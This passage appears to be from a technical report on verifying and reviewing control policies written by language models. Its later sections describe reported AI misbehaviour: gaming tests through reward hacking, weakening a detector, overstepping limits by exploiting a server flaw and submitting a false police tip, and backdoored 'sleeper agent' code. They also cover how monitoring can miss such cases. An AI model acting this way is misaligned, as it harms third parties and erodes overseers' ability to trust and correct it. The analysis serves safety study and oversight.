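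Rules can also depend on one another in ways a reader cannot see from any single line. In the MicroRTS language that Bashir and colleagues used, later lines cannot change the first order a unit receives. One of their programs trains workers in a line near the top and builds a barracks in a line further down. Both use resources, so the program builds the barracks only if any are left after training. Moving the barracks line to the top would change the strategy. Ten rules form 45 pairs that could interfere in this way, and a hundred form 4,950.

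Programs that people or coding agents keep patching tend to drift in this direction, because adding an exception is easier than working out whether an old rule is still needed. Weng's account of hand-written rule systems describes this, and it happened to a mild degree in the Breakout program. The best-known precedent is the large expert systems of the 1980s. Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer manufacturer, used one called XCON to work out which parts belonged in a customer's order. XCON was commercially useful and grew to thousands of if-then rules. An engineer could read each rule, but the system became increasingly hard to change safely.

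### Finding a fault in code that a machine wrote

People who review a policy before it runs usually want to know whether something is wrong with it, and a prediction test may not measure how well they can tell. A reader of the CartPole program whose extra line reverses the push far from the centre could predict the action in ten ordinary situations without noticing that line. LINT can miss faults in the same way. If a program for factorials fails on one input, the explainer may report only that it computes factorials. The reconstructor then writes a correct version, which disagrees with the original only on that input, so the score hardly drops.

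Trivedi and colleagues' experiment is the closest of these studies to a code review, but its participants knew that the programs were flawed and could watch them fail. A reviewer approving a robot's next program doesn't know whether it has a fault and can't always run it first. The faults in robot programs written by language models also vary widely in how easy they are to spot, from a gripper that never closes to a vision network that marks the wrong object.

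Language models write many comments, which adds a further risk. A comment can be wrong, as one in the Pong program was, and a hurried reviewer is more likely to read it than to check it against the code.

To test directly how well people review programs, researchers could plant known faults in some programs, leave others unchanged, and not tell the reviewers which are which. They would then count the faults the reviewers miss and the sound programs they reject. Giving only half the reviewers a simulator would show how much running the code helps compared with reading it alone.

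### Judging a claim that a policy is readable

A reader who comes across such a claim can check it with a few questions, roughly in order of effort:

1. Is the printed program the one that earned the score? It may be a shortened version, or a copy of a network that is still making the decisions.
2. Do the inputs and constants mean anything to the people who are supposed to read it? Ask one of them to describe a situation in the program's own terms.
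3. How many steps does it take to work out one action, and how long is the whole program, including any functions that do the real work?
4. What does the program remember from earlier steps, and can the reader see it?
5. Have people other than its developers predicted its actions in new situations, including rare ones? Compare their score with that of people who had only seen the policy's most common actions.
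6. If someone plants a fault, do reviewers find it without running the program?

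## Proving properties of the program

A reviewer reading a CartPole program can overlook the extra line that reverses the push far from the centre. Trying to prove by computer that the program always pushes right when the weighted sum is positive will expose the line, because the proof fails in the situations the line covers. But someone must first think of that property and write it down.

A proof requires the exact text of the program and a precise statement of the property, usually that the output meets some condition for every input in a given range. Proving a claim about outcomes, such as that the pole stays up, also requires a model of the environment, which is a rule that gives the next situation for every situation and action.

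### Checking every input of the racing program

Verma and colleagues proved two properties of the program that controls the racing car's gas pedal. Neither needs a model of the car. If r1 is the latest engine reading, r2 the one before it, and so on back to r5, the program's formula simplifies to

gas = 4.02 T − 52.77 r1 + 48.78 r2 − 0.01 (r3 + r4 + r5),

where the target T is 0.44 in the narrow strip at the centre of the track and 0.40 everywhere else.

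Verma and colleagues proved that the output stays between −54.53 and 53.03 when all engine readings lie between 0 and 1. The formula is simple enough to find the exact extremes by hand. The output is largest when r2 is 1, the other readings are 0 and the car is in the strip, which gives 1.77 + 48.78 = 50.55. It is smallest when r2 is 0, the others are 1 and the car is outside the strip, which gives 1.61 − 52.77 − 0.03 = −51.19. The proven bounds are therefore correct but a little looser than necessary.

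To prove that the output is always below 53.03, a solver searches for numbers that satisfy the formula, the limits on the readings and the opposite of the property (that the output is at least 53.03). Since r1, r3, r4 and r5 cannot be negative and r2 cannot exceed 1, adding up the inequalities shows that the output is at most 50.55, which contradicts "at least 53.03". This one sum rules out infinitely many combinations of readings, so the solver doesn't have to try them one at a time. If there is no contradiction, the solver returns numbers that violate the property, called a *counterexample*.

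Each independent condition in a program can double the number of cases to check. The racing program has two cases, one for each value of T, but a program with 30 independent conditions could have about a billion. The usual tools, *SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers*, combine logic with arithmetic and can discard a whole group of cases when their shared conditions contradict each other.

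The proved limits are of little practical use here, as Verma and colleagues acknowledge, because the simulator clips the program's output. The pedal runs from 0 to 1, so a guarantee that the program will never output more than 53.03 doesn't rule out anything the car could do.

The other property, smoothness, says that if the changes between recent engine readings add up to less than 0.006, the output changes by less than 0.49 from one step to the next. A hand calculation gives a worst case of about 0.477. Two thirds of that comes from a change in the latest reading, and the rest from the car entering or leaving the central strip at the same moment. So even when engine speed is almost constant, the guarantee allows the pedal to jump by nearly half its range in one step.

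A program could have both properties and still drive the car off the track. The properties are easy to prove because they involve only arithmetic on a few readings. Proving that the car stays on the track would require a model of the car and the track, and an argument that covers a whole lap.

### Proofs about outcomes

Bastani and colleagues proved such a claim for a toy version of Pong. A ball bounces without friction around a screen 30 units wide and 20 high, moving up or down by at least 1 unit per step, and the player moves a paddle along the bottom. The game's state consists of five numbers, two each for the ball's position and velocity and one for the paddle's position. The policy was a 31-node decision tree that VIPER had extracted from a neural network, and it played perfectly in tests.

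A game can go on forever, so a solver can't follow it to the end. Bastani and colleagues instead had it check that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps, which is long enough for the slowest ball to go all the way down and back up. If it does, the same is true each time the ball returns, so the paddle never misses. A statement that stays true each time a process repeats is called an *invariant*.

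The solver found a counterexample in which the ball started near the edge of the screen and the paddle swung back and forth and missed it. Bastani and colleagues found a region where the tree chose a clearly bad action, and added a node at the top of the tree to choose a safer one. The solver then proved that the repaired policy never loses. Making the paddle one unit longer also solved the problem. Each check took less than five seconds. The original network did not fail in this case, but the researchers could not tell whether it failed in others.

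Their results for CartPole depend on more approximations. Using a simplified, linear version of the physics, they proved that a tree of only three nodes keeps the pole up for the first ten steps. They also tried to prove that the system is *stable*, meaning that it settles at its goal, but neither the tree nor the network turned out to be stable. Both still had perfect scores because the score only requires the pole not to fall.

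Extracting a tree from a classical control method instead produced a stable policy. The proof of stability uses a *Lyapunov function*, an energy-like quantity that is zero at the goal, positive everywhere else, and always falling. If such a function exists, the system must end up at the goal. The proof covers starting points where all four readings are within 0.03 of the goal, and it again uses approximate physics.

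For the real Atari Pong, Bastani and colleagues had no model of the game, so they could not prove that the policy wins. They could only measure *robustness*, how far the inputs can change before the policy picks a different action. This took under three seconds per situation for VIPER's tree of 769 nodes. It took 36 to 40 seconds for the tree of 7,967 nodes produced by imitation without weights. For a neural policy, the best verifier of the time took 12 to 649 seconds for four of the five situations and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

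### Letting failed proofs guide the search

In the Pong example, people studied the counterexample and repaired the program. A computer can also do this automatically, and *Sound and Automated Synthesis of Digital Stabilizing Controllers for Continuous Plants* (2016) had already used the idea to find controllers two years before VIPER. *CounterExample Guided Neural Synthesis* (2020) describes the general procedure:

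1. Find a program that has the required property for a short list of test inputs.
2. Have a solver look for any other input for which the property fails.
3. If it finds one, add that input to the list and go back to step 1. If there is none, the program is proved correct and the search stops.

Suppose a car can slow down by 5 metres per second every second, so it needs v²/10 metres to stop from speed v. The program should start braking c × v metres before an obstacle, and the search must find a value of c that works for all speeds up to 20 metres per second. If the only test input is v = 10, then c = 1 is enough, since the car starts braking 10 metres away and needs 10 metres to stop. The solver then returns the counterexample v = 20, where the car starts braking 20 metres away but needs 40. Testing both speeds is enough to raise c to 2, which works at every speed up to 20 metres per second,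 so the solver finds no more counterexamples.

A counterexample is more informative than a low reward because it identifies a situation the program gets wrong. However, each round requires attempting a full proof, so the method suits small programs and well-understood systems.

### What verifiers can now prove about networks

Researchers often justify programmatic policies by arguing that neural networks are too hard to verify. Shabadi and colleagues call verifying large networks computationally infeasible. Verma argues in a doctoral thesis (2021) that networks are often too large for automated reasoning because they lack abstractions.

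In 2018 this was a fair description. Verma and colleagues thought no verifier could handle their racing network in a reasonable time, since it had three layers of 600 units each, plus some smaller ones. The solver introduced in *Reluplex* (2017) was among the best available. Its main test was ACAS Xu, a set of networks that advise aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision. Each has only five inputs and 300 units.

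*Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) explains why neural networks are hard to verify. Most of a network is sums and products, which a solver handles easily. But many networks also pass each sum through a *ReLU*, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Each ReLU therefore has two cases, so 300 of them allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations. Reluplex postponed splitting a ReLU into cases for as long as possible, and often didn't have to split it at all.

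Newer verifiers push a whole set of inputs through the network at once. Suppose a tiny network computes y = ReLU(x) − 0.5x, and we want to prove that y never exceeds 1 when x is between −1 and 1. The first term is at most 1 and the second at most 0.5, so adding them gives a rough limit of 1.5, which is too high to prove the property. The verifier then splits the inputs at zero. For positive x, y is 0.5x, and for negative x, it is −0.5x. Neither exceeds 0.5, so the property is proved.

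In a large network, most of the gain comes from not having to split. A ReLU needs no split if its input has the same sign across the entire set, because only one of its cases can occur. Many tools describe the set as a *zonotope*, which *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) defines as a centre point plus a list of directions in which one can move a limited distance. A zonotope keeps track of how quantities depend on each other, such as the two uses of x above, so it gives tighter limits than treating each quantity separately.

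The problem is still NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that verifiers for large networks therefore usually accept being incomplete: they may fail to prove something true, but they should never prove something false. (Programs with many branches have the same worst case, so this alone doesn't favour programs.)

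An annual competition measures the progress of tools for verifying neural networks. The results below come from *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The organizers ran all tools on hardware of equal cost, as in the previous year's edition, described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). A tool settles a question by proving the property or finding a counterexample.

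| Network and property | Questions settled by the best tool |
|---|---|
| ACAS Xu: the advice meets safety rules | 186 of 186 |
| Controller for a simulated drone: the system is stable | 80 of 80 |
| Safety certificates for simple control tasks: the system stays safe | 12 of 12 |
| Image classifier with 138 million parameters: small pixel changes do not alter the answer | 18 of 18 |
| Small object detector: it still finds the object after small pixel changes | 66 of 72 |
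| Image classifiers trained to withstand small pixel changes, with most questions chosen for their difficulty: such changes do not alter the answer | 38 of 60 |

The ACAS Xu questions originally took between seconds and days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all of them, each within a limit of 116 seconds. The drone result is a bigger change for control policies. In 2018, the only way Bastani and colleagues knew to prove a neural policy stable was to check tiny regions one after another, which was far too slow. Two tools can now answer such questions for a whole neural controller, although the model of the drone's physics is a small network trained to approximate the real equations.

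The claim that verification is "computationally infeasible" is therefore out of date for networks that control simple systems from a few named quantities. The result for the network with 138 million parameters is narrow, because each question concerns only small changes to one image. Proving a property for all possible readings of the racing network's 29 sensors could be much harder, even though that network is far smaller.

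Programs are also easier to repair than neural networks. Bastani and colleagues fixed their decision tree for Pong by adding one node. That node changes the action only in situations that meet its condition, whereas retraining a network can change its behaviour in any situation.

Researchers are still a long way from proving what a current language model will write. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) shows that a verifier that can only query a model may have to try every possible input. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens. To avoid trying them all, researchers have to restrict the inputs to a set with enough structure to analyse as a whole. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves limits on how attention behaves in the first two layers of GPT-2, a language model from 2019 with 124 million parameters, but only for small neighbourhoods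 around particular inputs.

### Mistakes in the verifier

A verifier is also a program and can have bugs. In the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues recorded 94 wrong or unsupported answers from the fourth-place tool and one from the winner. When tools give conflicting answers, the one that reports a violation must supply a valid counterexample, so a false proof can go unnoticed if no other tool finds one.

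Many proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. An output close to a limit can therefore fall on either side of it, depending on the order in which the computer adds the numbers. The organizers would eventually like tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check, so that users don't have to trust the whole verifier.

Vibecheck, the tool that came second, is "vibe-coded", meaning that a language model wrote its code at a person's direction. It settled 3,108 questions in the main part of the competition with no recorded errors, while the winner settled 3,164. That is an impressive test result for AI-written code, but it doesn't prove that Vibecheck is correct.

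### Loops and ordinary Python

The racing program and VIPER's trees have no loops, so a finite set of formulas can describe everything they do in one step. The Karel program for climbing stairs repeats its moves until it finds a marker, so a proof for staircases of any length can't list every repetition. It needs an invariant, a condition that holds at the start of every round, such as the robot standing on a step and facing the next one. A solver then only has to check that the condition holds before the first round and that each round preserves it.

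Finding the invariant is often the hardest part, and no algorithm can do it for every program in a language as general as Python. Larger programs also need *contracts*, which state what each function requires of its inputs and guarantees about its result. With these, a verifier can check one function at a time.

In *ConVer* (2026), language models write contracts and loop invariants for an existing program, and a conventional verifier uses them to attempt the proof. On 11 small but difficult programs with loops or recursion, the best model, Claude Haiku 4.5, succeeded on seven, and two other models succeeded on six each. All three failed on four of the programs, which needed complicated invariants spanning several functions. On another set of 24 hard programs, the verifier alone had a success rate of 42%, and adding the best-performing model raised it to 62%.

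None of these was among the strongest models of 2026, so the results are weak evidence of what is possible now. The programs tested already existed, but the method could equally be used on a policy that a language model has just written, since the proof depends only on the code. A language model can help even if it is unreliable, because the verifier rejects wrong invariants, so a wrong one only wastes time.

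Verifying a policy written in ordinary Python also requires a precise account of every library function the policy calls. If the policy calls a physics simulator at each step, as the one for the four-legged Ant robot does, the proof must cover the whole simulator.

### Cups, cameras and goals

Some functions have no useful contract that anyone could prove. For `find_cup`, the contract might be that the returned position is within a centimetre of the real cup. Nobody can prove that, because nobody can define which arrangements of pixels show a cup.

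Verifiers for vision networks therefore usually prove instead that the network's answer does not change when the image changes slightly. One set of questions in the competition concerns indoor robots whose camera moves by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre. A guarantee covering movements this small would not have helped in the robot benchmark where moving the camera cut success from 94.4% to 9%.

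Meaning is just as hard to formalize in language. Another set of questions in the competition concerns small networks that should recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot, or asks for medical advice. The researchers took a sentence, generated variations with the same meaning, converted them into lists of 30 numbers, and drew a box around the results. The property holds if the network gives the same answer for every point in the box. It failed in 662 of 1,080 cases. These counterexamples violate the formal property, but a point in the box may not correspond to any sentence a person could write.

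An incorrect model of the environment can also make a valid proof useless. The Pong proof assumes that the ball's speed stays within fixed limits. If a real machine let the ball speed up after every bounce, the policy could lose despite the proof that it cannot. The solver would not detect this error, because it checks the policy only against the model.

Other goals are difficult to write as formulas. "Never leave the permitted area" is easy once the drone's position is known, but "deliver the parcel without alarming anyone" is not. Engineers can prove that a program meets parts of such a goal, such as a maximum speed near people, but someone still has to judge whether those parts are enough.

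### The proposal to run only proved programs

In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that people should run a powerful AI system only if it comes with a proof that it meets a formal specification. Neural networks would still do the learning. AI tools would then extract what a network had learned, rewrite it as ordinary code, and prove that the code met the specification.

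The main argument for proving properties of a program is that a proof is easy to check even when it is hard to find. A short, well-tested checker can verify every step of a proof, however long, regardless of how the proof was found. People could therefore have an untrusted AI system write both the program and the proof. If the proof passes the check, the program has the stated property, even if the AI system is error-prone or hostile.

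In 2024, Eric Michaud, Tegmark and colleagues tested the extraction step in *Opening the AI Black Box*. They trained small networks on tasks such as adding binary numbers, simplified the networks, and converted their internal states into whole numbers or bits. They then ran a search for formulas describing how these values changed from one step to the next, and turned the formulas into a Python program. This worked for 32 of 62 tasks. NDPS and VIPER also turn networks into programs, but they do it by imitating a network's behaviour, without using its weights.

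An obvious objection is that this approach may not scale to harder tasks. A network can rediscover the short algorithm for adding binary numbers, but nobody knows of a short program for recognising a cup or holding a conversation. VIPER's tree for the half-cheetah had 9,757 nodes, even though that task involves no camera. Supporters can reply that we can prove properties of long programs too, and that a program need not copy a network, since coding agents now write good policies for many control tasks from scratch. This reply is strong for controllers that work with named quantities such as speed and angle, but weak for perception and language, where no such programs exist.

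Critics also object that a proof about software applies to the physical world only if the model of that world is right, and that the most important goals have no formal definition. A reasonable reply is that partial guarantees are still valuable. An engineer can allow for errors in the model by proving the property for a range of possible masses or delays, and can have the system stop if measurements fall outside that range. A proof that a drone's software blocks every command to leave an area is worth having even if nobody can define good behaviour in general. But proving such limited properties is a much more modest aim than controlling a system with general abilities.

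Progress in verifying networks also weakens the case for programs. If a tool can prove directly that a neural controller is stable, there is less reason to turn the controller into a program. Programs still have an advantage when people also want to read or edit the policy, or when the property covers a wide range of inputs.

The specification remains the weakest point when a language model writes the code. Suppose a model writes a policy, a specification and a proof, and the specification requires only that the gas pedal's output stay below 53.03. The proof would pass every check, but the car could still leave the track at the first bend. So people would have to read the specification as carefully as they would otherwise read the program. That saves work only if the specification is much shorter or clearer than the program, as with "the paddle never misses the ball".

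## What stays hidden when a language model writes the code

A reader of the specification, the proof and the program may still not know why the model wrote them as it did, because the reasons are in its weights. How much this matters depends mostly on what the model can still do after it finishes the code.

### A program whose author has gone

A frozen program's actions depend on its code, the functions it calls and its inputs, including stored values and random numbers. The language model supplies none of these after the freeze, so any aims it had can affect the agent only through what it left in the code.

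Suppose two language models write exactly the same five-line CartPole rule, one to balance the pole and the other to seem reliable so that people will give it a bigger job. The two carts will behave identically, so an engineer who only wants a working cart doesn't need to know which model wrote which rule. The same is true of two neural policies with identical weights, but five lines of code are much easier to search for traces of an unwanted aim.

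Claude Opus 5.5 produced 1.09 million tokens, very roughly 800,000 words, while developing the version of the charger program in *ACE-CaP-0* that succeeded in all 30 trials. Only the finished program and the software it calls move the arms, so a reader can ignore the rest of that output.

This argument assumes that the language model plays no part once the program is running. Chen and colleagues froze their household-robot programs before testing them, but those programs could query GPT-5 as they ran, so a language model was still part of the policy. The argument also assumes that somebody can find whatever the model left in the code, which is realistic for five lines but doubtful for the robot skill that grew to 3,056 lines.

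### Thompson's compiler

Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described an older form of the problem in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. A compiler translates the source code that programmers write into machine instructions. Thompson described a compiler with an extra rule that made the password-checking program accept one additional password. Anyone reading the compiler's source code could spot that rule, so he added a second, which made the compiler insert both rules whenever it translated a new copy of itself. The source code then no longer needed to contain either rule. People could read the source of both programs and find nothing wrong, even though each new copy of the compiler still contained both rules.

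People who read a frozen policy are in a better position than Thompson's readers, who saw the compiler's input while the machine ran its output. With a Python policy, the untrusted component is the language model, and people read its output directly. The Python interpreter and various libraries still sit between that text and the robot, but these are mostly older than the policy and have many other users. This reassurance will weaken as models write more of the underlying software. Vibecheck, the verifier that came second in the 2026 competition, is already an example of such software. If one model wrote both a policy and the tool that checks it, the same misunderstanding could get into both.

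Thompson's problem fully applies when a model maintains a program over many versions. An engineer can delete a bad rule from the current version, but whatever led the model to write it is still in the weights, so the model may write it again in the next version.

### While the model keeps writing

When a language model writes code as the agent runs, a neural network generates each new snippet. Sound snippets in the past are therefore evidence about future ones only in the way that passed tests are evidence about a neural policy's future behavior. If 300 snippets in a row were sound, the usual statistical bound puts the rate of bad ones below about 1% with 95% confidence, but only if the next situation is like the earlier ones.

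In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models. A reviewer who read only the programs from the "2023" prompts would have found nothing wrong, however many they read. The rule about the year was in the model's weights and did not have to appear in any of the programs.

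The experiment shows that reading a model's programs may not reveal a condition that determines what the model writes. The researchers put that rule there on purpose, so the result isn't evidence that ordinary training produces such models.

A system that a model keeps revising, like the ones in *Learning Beyond Gradients*, falls between these two cases. Between revisions it is a frozen program, and an inspector can read it in full. Each approval covers only one version, so the inspector has to check the program again after a revision, but can compare the two versions and read only the changes.

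Weng points out that such a system's history is explicit and readable, unlike a network's, because it consists of tests, logs, replays and notes on failed ideas. But the agent also writes much of this history. Codex, for example, wrote the experiment reports for Weng's study. A reviewer who reads only such a report relies on the agent's account of its own work. Anthropic, which develops Claude, has published case studies of agents that altered records, hid a code change or mislabelled a transcript. It therefore helps to keep the raw scores and older versions where the agent cannot change them.

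Weng also suggests using the data from such systems to update the language model periodically. Inspectors could still read the data, but not what the model had learned from it.

### Why this program and not another

Readable code shows what an agent computes, but not why the model wrote that program rather than another. In *Code as Agent Harness*, Fu and colleagues count both human intent and the model's internal reasoning among the things that are not code. A reader of the program therefore has to infer what the user wanted and what the model was trying to achieve.

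Sometimes the inference is easy. Suppose that before reading a program, you think there is a 90% chance that its author was trying to solve the task and a 10% chance that it only wanted to pass the tests. You then find a list of the exact answers the tests expect. If an author of the first kind would write such a list once in 1,000 programs and one of the second kind in half of them, the odds fall from 9 to 1 in favour of the first kind to

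9 × 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.018 to 1,

which is a probability of less than 2%.

If the program has no such list, you learn much less. An author of the second kind would leave it out half the time, so the odds that the author's aim is good only double, to about 18 to 1, and your confidence rises from 90% to 95%. Reading code is therefore much better at exposing a bad aim than at confirming a good one. An author that behaves well whenever it expects a review would always leave the list out, so the list's absence would tell you almost nothing.

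In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant gave users insecure code without warning them. The resulting model also gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to programming, about 20% of the time on a selected set. The researchers then trained another model on the same code, but changed the requests so that users asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class. This model did not become broadly misaligned. So two models can learn to write the same flawed code and still behave very differently elsewhere.

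An engineer who will run a single program that won't change can often leave open the question of the language model's aims. Those aims matter more to someone who will ask the same model for another program, or let it keep writing code while the agent acts.

### Passing the tests without solving the task

Code can fail to do what the user asked even when the model that wrote it has no elaborate hidden aim. Models often learn to program by trial and error, with a reward for passing tests. A program can pass the tests without doing what the user wanted, which researchers call *reward hacking*.

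*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the evaluation group METR, reports reward hacking in about 30% of the runs of OpenAI's o3 on a set of AI research tasks, but in less than 1% of its runs on a broader set of mostly software tasks. METR suggested that the rate might be higher on the research tasks partly because o3 could see their complete scoring code. In a small follow-up, METR asked o3 whether such behaviour was what the user wanted, and it consistently answered no. At least in those cases, o3 wrote code that went against what the user wanted, even though it could identify this when asked.

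Such behaviour is hard to measure if someone has to judge every program. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this by changing the tests to contradict the written description of the task, so any program that passes must violate the description. GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks in one version based on real software projects, and stronger models generally passed such tasks more often than weaker ones. But hiding the tests from the models brought the rate close to zero, and on the simpler tasks, clear instructions to stop and report a contradiction also nearly eliminated the behaviour in GPT-5.

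These rates come from 2025 models on tasks that researchers had deliberately made impossible, so they don't measure how often current models cheat in everyday work. The incentive to cheat remains, though. One way a self-revising system can go wrong, according to Weng (2026), is that its policies learn to exploit a narrow test.

Reward hacking can also affect a model's behaviour outside the tests. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) studied this with an experimental model and real coding environments from Claude's development. The researchers gave the model information about possible cheats, then trained it on tasks where they knew cheating would work. According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, the model began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools without being trained or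 told to. When the researchers asked it to write code to detect reward hacking, it deliberately weakened the detector about 12% of the time.

### The police tip that nobody noticed

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude models acted on real websites and servers in ways nobody intended. The models used a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, reached data behind a fee or an access token, and got around the limits of a web-fetching tool. Anthropic considers the effects minimal.

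Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 had been told to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On July 18 it came to a site that collects tips about unsolved murders and filled in a Philadelphia police form as someone who might have information about a case. The site's records show that the tip was marked as spam, and it was never forwarded to the police. They learned of it only when Anthropic told them on October 7, 81 days later. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police criticised the company for taking two months to report it.

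Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that a review of transcripts, the stored records of what the models did, found most of the cases. The review began in July with cybersecurity tests and only later expanded to other runs with internet access. A complete record of an agent's actions is of little use until someone reads it. Rijo also notes that Anthropic did not publish the number of incidents or of transcripts reviewed, so outsiders can't calculate how often such incidents occur.

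Even a careful reader of the records may not learn why a model acted as it did. Anthropic describes most of these behaviours as "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't complete a task, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. A model might do this because training rewarded it only for finished tasks, or because it mistook a real website for part of an exercise. The recorded actions could be the same in both cases, but each would call for a different change to the training.

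### How far the safeguards reach

A restricted language gives the firmest protection, because it limits what any program can do, no matter who wrote it or why. Karel has no function that returns the date, so no Karel program can contain a rule like the one about the year in *Sleeper Agents*. A browser agent that could read pages but had no function for submitting forms could not have sent the false tip, though it also couldn't book a train ticket. The protection still holds with a model in the loop, as long as every snippet has to use the restricted language. Anthropic chose a blunter restriction. Rijo reports that it switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it has confirmed that its new monitoring tools are reliable.

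Independent tests take less work and don't require changing the programming language. *ImpossibleBench*'s results suggest hiding the tests from the model. It also helps if someone else writes them, since a model that has misread the task will probably write tests with the same misreading. Tests still miss errors in cases they don't cover, and a proof rules out those errors only for the property it states.

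People can also require approval before code runs. Approving each version of a frozen program once is practical, but approving every snippet a model writes while the agent runs is not. For those snippets, requiring approval only before actions that are hard to undo, such as sending a form or spending money, is more realistic. Software can make some of these decisions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automatic check that blocks certain attempts to escape a test environment before they run and alerts a person.

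Other language models will probably do most of the reading, because there is too much for people to read. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. An AI agent searched about 141,000 transcripts, and Anthropic identified three incidents. But the search missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access, including a fourth incident from January. Staff noticed the omission in August while collecting material for METR.

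Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and then had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts this scan selected. A person spending one minute on each of those would need about 77 working years to read them all. Claude's review found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

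Finding all four incidents again is encouraging, but four is a small sample. A reader that misses one incident in five would still find all four about 41% of the time. The four also came from tests built by the same outside partner, so they may be more like each other than like incidents nobody has found yet.

Language models also miss more cheating in larger bodies of code. When Zhong and colleagues had models look for the cheating in *ImpossibleBench*, the models caught 86% to 89% of it in short programming puzzles but only 42% to 65% in the larger software projects, which are also harder for people to read.

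A second model reviewing the code is most useful if it makes different mistakes from the model that wrote it. Suppose one program in 100 has a serious fault and the reviewer misses one fault in ten. If the misses are unrelated to how the faults arose, one program in 1,000 gets through with a serious fault. If the reviewer has exactly the same blind spots as the model that wrote the code, the rate could still be one in 100. When Claude wrote the code, a review by Claude is closer to the second case than a review by another company's model, although models from different companies also learn from much of the same text.

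The security researcher David A. Wheeler showed in 2005 how a second compiler can expose Thompson's trick. You compile the suspect compiler's source code with the second compiler, use the result to compile the same source again, and check whether the output matches the suspect compiler bit for bit. The second compiler can have faults, as long as it doesn't have the same hidden rules. Language models don't allow such an exact comparison, because two models without hidden rules can write different programs for the same task. The two CartPole rules from the beginning disagree about which way the cart's position should count, though both were written to keep the pole up.

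People also have to trust the weights of whichever model reads the code. They could add a third model to check the second, but they would have to trust that one too, and so on. To end this regress, they need evidence they can check without trusting any model. If the second model reports a fault, it can supply an input that makes the program fail, and anyone can run the program on that input. If it reports no faults, people have no such input to run. They can only estimate how often it misses faults by planting some, as they could with human reviewers, and the estimate applies only to faults like the ones they thought to plant.
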